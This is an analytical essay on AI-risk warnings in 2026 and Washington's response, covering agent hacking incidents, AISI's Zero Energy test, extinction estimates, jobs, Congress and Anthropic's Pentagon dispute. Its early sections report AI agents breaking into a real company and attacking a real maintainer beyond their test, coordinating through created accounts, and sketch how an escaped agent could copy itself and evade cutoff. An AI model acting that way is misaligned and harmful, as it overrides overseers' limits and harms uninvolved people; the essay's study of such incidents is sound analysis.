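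AISI's choices contributed to this. It had given the models internet access, so Mythos 5 did not have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' protections against hacking and had not told the models to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution, but Mythos 5 also overstepped in other runs where it had everything it needed.

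The agents cooperated in a way nobody had designed, which bears directly on Amodei's fear of swarms. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those accounts.

A charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, as it repeatedly stated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scene with simulated responses. They edited the model's summary of its own work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every sample. When they also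 added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would do real harm. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, was the exception, and it may have held back partly because it suspected a test. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models. Still, the experiment makes it less likely that the attacks were honest mistakes. It also suggests that a developer cannot establish that a model is safe by asking it which actions would be wrong.

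These cases seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' work, which found the four break-ins the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. However, Anthropic was checking itself, and it used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that looked suspicious. Its previous, smaller search had missed one of the four. Four in 481 million is also not a meaningful accident rate, because many of those records came from settings where the model had no chance to reach the internet.

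### Breaking into a well-defended network

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during tests over the summer, mostly by basic means. In early October a critic could therefore reply that careful organisations had little to fear. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, supported that view. It found that the new OpenAI model was a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

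That reply became much weaker on 1 December, when AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months designing, building and securing. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. A security firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped with the design or reviewed it. The table combines figures from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

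| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. As recently as April, the best result was Claude Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

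In this test, the safeguards were off again, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A member of the public therefore could not expect the same result from aiming the released model at a company.

AISI nevertheless said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A test on one simulated network is better evidence of the second ability than of the first.

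### How far is this from taking over the internet?

In December 2026 it was too early to judge Amodei's forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet, because its deadline falls between March and September 2027. But the tests do show that hacking ability, one part of the forecast, was growing as quickly as he feared.

A botnet that covered the internet would have to survive after its victims noticed it and spread across an enormous variety of machines, and no test has shown either. Zero Energy had no defenders, and Hugging Face removed its intruder after discovering it. Conficker, one of the largest botnets on record, infected several million computers in 2008 and 2009, while the internet now connects many billions of devices.

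The agents would also need computing power. A frontier model runs on expensive chips in data centres and could not run on a hijacked home router. Breaking into a million networks like Zero Energy, at $168 each, would take $168 million of computing, although most real networks would be easier and cheaper to enter. An escaped agent that still ran on its developer's computers would stop when the developer cut it off. To avoid that, it would have to copy itself to other suitable machines and keep control of them. It could instead write simpler malicious software that spreads without it.

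The agents in the summer's incidents also had narrow aims. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective, a good test result, far beyond what the researchers intended. Taking over the internet would be an odd way to pass a test, but an agent with a hard enough task might find a large number of hijacked computers useful, even if it did not seek power for its own sake.

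The damage Amodei described is more plausible than the takeover. NotPetya, malicious software that spread by itself from Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide by one American official's estimate. An attack would have to be at least 20 times as costly to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it would not need to control anywhere near the whole internet. "The entire internet" is the most alarmist phrase in the essay, and he could have made his point without it.

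Meanwhile, people were using AI agents to carry out cyberattacks on purpose. As late as 3 November, experts had not seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It also found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good basic security could have prevented nearly all of the attacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This supports Amodei's warnings about criminals and hostile states, but it is not evidence of loss of control, because the agents were doing what their users wanted.

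The NCSC, an official agency with no AI models or shares to sell, was worried about the same trend as Amodei. Its *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, a later date and a smaller disaster than Amodei predicted.

### Has AI caused mass unemployment?

Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. His forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030.

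The US unemployment rate was a little above 4% in early 2026. At 10%, about 17 million people would be out of work, more than twice as many as at that time. The rate last reached 10% in 2020, during the pandemic, and before that in 2009, after the financial crisis. The figures for early 2026 showed no sign that a comparable rise had started.

The evidence of trouble for young workers is stronger. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined payroll records from millions of American workers. They found that since the spread of generative AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to it had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, even after accounting for problems that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. One would expect this pattern if companies were using AI for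 tasks they used to give to beginners.

In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported in *Labor market impacts of AI* that unemployment had not risen systematically since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. This finding deserves some weight because it fit poorly with their chief executive's forecast. They also found tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had earlier matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found practically no effect of chatbots on pay or hours.

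All these studies describe the recent past, and the Danish one covers chatbots that were far weaker than the agents of late 2026. Companies also tend to stop hiring before they dismiss people, and a graduate who cannot find work may go back to university and never appear in the unemployment figures. So the evidence doesn't refute a forecast that runs to 2030. But a 13% relative fall in one age group is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, and the early end of Amodei's range has passed without mass unemployment. He had already softened this warning by June, and on the evidence so far it is the one of his warnings that critics could most fairly call alarmist.

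### What does a 10% chance of extinction mean?

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for extinction expresses how strongly he believes it will happen, and it can't be checked the way a weather forecast can. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain is reliable if it rains on about one in ten of the days with that forecast, which anyone can count. No such count is possible for human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would survive to record it.

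A decade without a catastrophe would not settle the matter either. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe over ten years at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. The first expert gives a safe decade a 90% chance and the second gives it 99%, so ten safe years should raise the observer's confidence in the second expert only from 50% to about 52%.

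One person's estimate can also change depending on what counts as a catastrophe. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on human feedback, gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which is closer in meaning to the second, broader outcome.

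Informed people disagree widely even when they answer similar questions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within 30 years. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts debated the risk with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events.

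| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton, 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | Within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of power | No date | 5% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
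| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

The survey and the tournament predate the advances of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the participants would say now. They do show that Hubinger's figure was high but not eccentric. More than a third of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

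Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that such figures are too unreliable to guide policy because there are no past cases or accepted theory to base them on. They are right that the numbers look more precise than they are. But a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and that decision implies a view of the risk. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means an average of 80 million deaths. Someone who accepts 1% has a strong reason to support inexpensive precautions such as outside testing. The difference between 1% and 10% matters more for costly measures such as a long halt to development.

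### The arguments behind the numbers

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." He thinks human-level AI will require a different design, because language models learn mainly from text and so lack the understanding of the physical world, the memory and the ability to plan that real intelligence needs. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In his view, people have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers need not build it into a machine. He expects safety to improve along with the technology, as it did with jet engines, which nobody could have made safe before they existed.

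The argument about planning is less convincing now that language models complete long programming jobs by themselves, even if their physical understanding is still limited. LeCun's point about domination is stronger, because nothing in the incidents at OpenAI and AISI suggests that a model had a drive to gain power over people.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, may make a better sceptical case. They distinguish a system's abilities from the power that people give it, and expect institutions to hand over important decisions slowly. They argue that developers can control even very capable systems with ordinary methods such as limited access, monitoring and audits. AISI's experience partly supports them. It concluded that it needed monitoring that could block an agent during a test and tighter limits on internet access, both familiar security measures. But AISI had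 failed to take these measures in time, even though it specialises in the dangers of AI. Companies also have a commercial reason to give agents more access, because that makes the agents more useful.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, which are only a stand-in for what people want, and models are learning to get those scores in ways nobody intended. On his argument, a sufficiently capable model might work out that it could score higher if people couldn't correct it or switch it off, even if it had no desire to dominate them.

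The Hugging Face attack is a small example of what he means, since the agents broke into a real company to do better on a test. The finding that models carry out attacks yet acknowledge the harm if asked also fits. Neither comes close to showing that AI systems could defeat a determined human effort to stop them, or that they would keep control afterwards. Christiano has to extrapolate to reach that conclusion, and three years is a very short time for that to happen. The sceptics also extrapolate when they assume that containment will improve faster than the models do. After the Zero Energy results, that assumption needs more defence than it did when Huang dismissed the predictions in September.

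### Can a true warning do harm?

Moreno complained of panic, and an accurate warning can still do more harm than good. People who conclude that nothing can save them may stop trying. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for such effects in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), which combined experiments, many of them about health, on about 27,000 people. Frightening messages generally moved people's attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do. That finding gives some support to Bessent's complaint about "alarmism without solutions", but it is a reason to state the solutions more prominently, not to adopt a more cheerful tone.

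Another worry is that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The experiment measured reactions to only a few headlines, so it can't show how years of such news would affect people's concerns.

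Warnings that seem not to come true can also reduce public trust. In February 2019, when Amodei was a research leader at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have cited the episode ever since. Amodei runs the same risk with his forecast for 2027. If no swarm has attacked by September of that year, many people will conclude that he was wrong, even if better safeguards prevented an attack.

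There is more troubling evidence that warnings speed up the development they warn against. Altman and Musk had both publicly worried about superintelligence when they helped found OpenAI in 2015, and Amodei and others left it to start Anthropic partly because they wanted more attention to safety. Each new company added to the competition that Amodei now blames for the danger. In 2023 Altman wrote that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of extinction by AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate the development of human-level AI, because his writing had interested so many people in it. A warning in 2026 was probably less likely to start a race, because the largest technology companies were already competing and spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

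## Did the three critics speak for Washington?

Huang, Bessent and Moreno held views close to those of President Trump and the Republican leaders who decided what Congress voted on, but they did not speak for Congress as a whole. Some Republicans wanted new AI laws, at least one senior Democrat thought the warnings were wrong, and several members who wanted action distrusted the executives asking for it. Democrats generally favoured stricter rules than Republicans did, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties.

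### Trump's position

In a series of posts on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he also asked why an industry's leaders would request rules that could bankrupt them, and claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

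Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put fears about AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. That made it riskier for Republicans to disagree with him, because those who took the warnings seriously could now seem to be siding with his enemies.

Trump more plausibly meant that talk of extinction was a hoax than that every danger from AI was. He also wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Taken literally, the posts contradict each other, because if every danger were a hoax, there would have been nothing to stop. He seems to have thought the government could deal with lesser problems under existing law, since he wrote that it already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

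Trump's administration may have been introducing AI rules in private while he rejected them in public. It had written a framework for reviewing new models but had not published it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

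Bessent agreed with Trump that companies should restrain themselves and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. But he disagreed with Trump about the danger, since he wanted the government to prepare for a catastrophe and exchange warnings with Beijing. Moreno repeated Trump's point about the American lead and used Trump's new name for AI, but he accepted that frontier AI carried risks and complained about panic. News outlets did not quote either man calling the risks a hoax.

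Bessent argued on CNBC on 21 September that worried companies should slow down by themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson had given the same advice six days earlier. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," Johnson said, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that companies should slow down if they wanted to, but that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

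David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, went further than the three critics by blaming the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Huang, Bessent and Moreno had accused people of exaggerating or avoiding responsibility, but none had alleged an organised campaign.

### Republicans who took the warnings seriously

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 10 September over its models' attack on Hugging Face. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sent the company 16 questions and considered it reckless for continuing to test after it detected the behaviour. He also cited the recent warnings about existential risk in support of his inquiry, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). By contrast, Moreno,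 a fellow Republican, later complained of panic.

On 30 September, the day after the White House lunch, Hawley held a hearing on AI agents that hack without instructions. He had just announced a bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking could apply to AI companies.

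Hawley and Bessent both wanted AI companies to pay for the harm they cause, but Bessent was content with existing law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that hacking laws could be of limited use in some cases because they require proof of intent. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. Hawley's proposal was weaker because a victim would have to prove recklessness. That is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would help victims only if they could still sue for negligence as well.

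Most of the other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stayed closer to Trump. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, although Ernst also acknowledged fears about the technology. Ashley Moody asked the witnesses about AI-driven fraud, harm to children and ways for companies to report incidents.

Other Republicans disagreed with Trump in part:

- Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules itself. Congress could then turn some of them into law.
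- Anna Paulina Luna, a representative from Florida, called for a special session of Congress on AI the day after Coxon's resignation.
- Mike Rounds, a senator from South Dakota, wrote to the White House on 13 October with the Democrat Maria Cantwell. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* reports that they asked for stronger federal standards and for independent tests of advanced models by government laboratories and qualified outside bodies.

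Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the populist right, had long wanted much more than this. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. On 15 September 2026 he appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington, where Bernie Sanders also spoke. Wallstreetcn, which carried 李's report, described Bannon and Sanders in a related headline as supporters of a slowdown from the right and the left.

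John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, was closer to Moreno. He told Axios that AI executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI's value to the public. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found the same irritation among lawmakers and White House advisers, who complained that executives alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. This is a fair criticism of how the industry communicates, but it does not address whether the warnings are true, since a technology can offer both great benefits and grave dangers.

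### Democrats who distrusted the companies

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, wanted more than the slowdown Amodei proposed. Before Amodei's essay appeared, Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would introduce a bill to "pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether".

Other Democrats focused more on who was giving the warnings. Ro Khanna, a representative whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, objected to executives such as Altman telling the world to accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits. "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," he said. Chris Murphy, a senator from Connecticut, told Curi that voters hated Trump's closeness to technology billionaires. He wanted Democrats to campaign against the industry's political spending and its data centres.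 Moreno also criticised the executives, but he wanted Amodei to reassure people, while Khanna and Murphy thought the public needed protection from the industry.

Democrats also disagreed among themselves about the danger. A senior Democrat on a House committee took a view similar to Huang's. The Democrat, who spoke anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

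### What Warren and Blumenthal asked

Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Bessent and other officials on 5 October, the day Moreno wrote to Amodei. They accused the administration of serving the interests of technology executives, and asked how a plan for compulsory testing had become a voluntary one. 李 describes the changes that the senators traced, relying partly on press reports:

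1. In May, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, drafted a plan with a compulsory 60-day government evaluation of frontier models. A 75-day trial with a limited number of users would follow. The government could block a model if it found the risks unacceptable.
2. Executives at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies objected. The administration then made the scheme voluntary and narrowed its coverage.
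3. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly took their own concerns to Trump. The testing period shrank from 90 days to 30, and Trump signed the order in June.

The order of events suggests that lobbying worked, but does not prove it. Trump already opposed strict rules, and officials may have had their own doubts about the draft. The companies also had a reasonable objection to how long the tests would take. Evaluation and trial together would have taken 135 days, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months of GPT-6 Astra, so a company could support compulsory tests and still think these were too slow.

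The senators asked for evidence that could settle the matter: records of meetings and correspondence with the companies, successive drafts of the order, and the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire. They also asked whether the administration had consulted anyone outside the industry, such as independent evaluators, consumer groups or operators of critical infrastructure, and what the government would do if a model failed its tests. Bessent had just told Axios that the administration could intervene against an unsafe model, and an answer would have shown whether it had a procedure for doing so. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported the letter.

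Anthropic's reported part in this makes it harder to see the company as the only one in the industry calling for regulation. Bessent had complained in September that AI companies wanted the government to take over their responsibilities, while Warren and Blumenthal suspected that the companies had persuaded the government to leave them alone. Companies can try to do both, for example by asking Congress for a law while working to weaken the rules an agency is writing.

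### Did panic distract from existing law?

The American Prospect, a left-wing magazine, criticised the Democrats who had responded to Coxon by calling for emergency legislation. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called mass panic "the most hostile setting for sound public policy" and asked why anyone would panic instead of using existing laws. They feared "cartelization", in which frightened legislators would let the largest companies coordinate. They also suggested that the companies might want a slowdown because they were investing so much. That explanation fits Anthropic less well, since it was already profitable.

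Huang had also said that existing laws were sufficient, but he was arguing that the industry should be free to build quickly. Wimbish and Dayen wanted the government to use its powers against the companies. Ohm cited one such power at the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission's existing authority to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

Some evidence counts against the claim that panic was a distraction. By late October the commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi, so the alarm had not stopped the government from using existing law. A long campaign for new legislation could still take time and attention away from enforcement. But existing law mostly applies after harm has occurred, and nobody can use it to require a test before a model's release.

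### Why Congress did not act

Several members of both parties were already working on bills together. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another proposal that Senate negotiators were drafting.

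| Proposal | Who was behind it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing programme | Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department would test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Large developers would publish safety frameworks, and state laws on AI development would lapse for three years |
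| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Powerful models would need an off switch, and the Department of Homeland Security could order shutdowns |
| Senate draft | Senate negotiators | Companies would owe the public a duty of care, and the government could block unsafe models |

The Senate draft was the closest to what Amodei had asked for, because it included a power to block models. It would also have overridden state AI laws. This federal preemption divided people who otherwise wanted regulation. Companies prefer one national rule to many state rules, but a weak national law could leave the public with less protection than it already had. Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

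None of these proposals was close to becoming law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so neither party could pass one alone, and Johnson planned no AI safety vote in the House before a six-week recess. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of the White House lunch that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The critics therefore got the self-regulation they preferred that autumn without needing a majority.

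### What the public thought

A majority of Americans saw AI as bad for society, according to a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that Curi cited on 24 October. The poll supports Curtis's view that the industry had failed to win people over, but it does not show that warnings like Amodei's were the cause, because people had many other reasons to dislike AI, including lost jobs and data centres built near their homes.

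Older surveys that repeated the same question are more useful for judging causes. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. During those months, ChatGPT became popular and hundreds of experts publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Either or both could have caused the rise.

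In June 2025 the figure was 50%. Amodei had made his forecast about entry-level jobs a few weeks earlier, so that warning evidently did not cause a large jump in general concern. Coxon's resignation received far more attention and may have had a different effect. Measuring that effect would require asking the same question shortly before and after September 2026, and preferably comparing people who had heard the warnings with people who had not.

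The public also favored AI rules more than a year before Moreno accused Amodei of spreading panic. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Large majorities of both parties' supporters chose the rules, so the public was less divided than Congress. The question combined safety with data security, however, so some respondents may have been thinking of their personal information rather than rogue agents.

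## How did Anthropic and the administration stand before October?

By October 2026, Anthropic and the Trump administration had been quarrelling and making up for about a year. A White House adviser had already accused the company of fear-mongering in October 2025. The most damaging quarrel was with the Pentagon, over what the military could do with Claude rather than how Amodei talked. Meanwhile, other departments were asking Anthropic for access to its most capable model.

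### Sacks's accusation of October 2025

The dispute began with an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who then led its policy work. He called AI a "real and mysterious creature" and wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where it was heading. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

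Regulatory capture means companies gaining enough influence over regulation to turn it to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Amodei (2025) replied a week later with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed the company's work with the government, including a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1. He said Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's big budget bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, because it offered no federal rules in their place. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

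Amodei had the stronger argument about startups. The California law that Anthropic supported requires developers to publish their safety procedures, and it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Because the law applies to Anthropic and spares small competitors, it is poorly suited to crushing them. The 99–1 vote also makes it hard to blame one company for the states' interest in regulating AI.

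But Amodei said little about the charge of fear-mongering. He wrote that Anthropic believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" and did not mention Clark's essay. He gave nearly the same answer to Huang and the other executives at the White House a year later.

In early December 2025, Amodei went to Washington to repair relations. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that he met administration officials and senators of both parties to discuss AI policy, export controls and the race with China. Anthropic was in a much worse dispute within weeks.

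### The limits on military use

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of Claude: "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a later court opinion:

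- On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept the new wording by 27 February.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk".
- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as was practical, and within 180 days at most.

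Trump went further than Hegseth and told every government agency to stop using Anthropic's products. By April, the litigation had put that instruction on hold.

The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. That is reasonable, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. But American law allows a good deal that Anthropic wanted to rule out. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and it lets agencies buy some kinds of personal data about Americans without a warrant. A company may also decline to sell a product for uses it objects to, and the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract and bought from someone else.

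The label ended a contract and also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The contract was worth $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year, which was under 2% of the $7 billion annual revenue rate that Amodei reported in October 2025. Losing contractors as customers, and alarming others, could cost Anthropic far more.

### Two courts and two designations

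The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, concluding that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on how to use AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

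Explaining the ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. This fear has some basis, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a customer cannot easily see how. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and asked to keep them in the contract, which a company planning secret sabotage would have had little reason to do.

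The two rulings are compatible, since they concern different laws. Officials can also both have a real security worry and want to punish a critic. The San Francisco ruling matters more to the question of whether criticising the administration was risky, because the court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for what the company said.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it disagreed and was "considering all options, including further review". A month later, its prospectus still listed the dispute as a risk to investors.

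### How Mythos reopened the door

In April, while that fight was in the courts, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed officials and helped persuade the White House to support some safety measures after all.

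Mythos also made Anthropic useful to the administration. On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, who would complain of "alarmism without solutions" less than six months later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos, partly because hackers with similar tools might break into the financial system. A person familiar with Bessent's thinking said Bessent understood that Anthropic was a private company but saw "a role for government to play here".

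Both sides had agreed to keep the Pentagon dispute separate. Afterwards the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", and Anthropic called it "a productive discussion". One official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models. Another official complained that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government" and was succeeding.

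The second official's complaint resembles Sacks's theory that Anthropic profits from fear. Mythos did help the company regain access to the White House. But agencies wanted the model because it could do what Anthropic said it could, and they would soon have lost interest in a false alarm. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's label and use new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

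### From compulsory to voluntary testing

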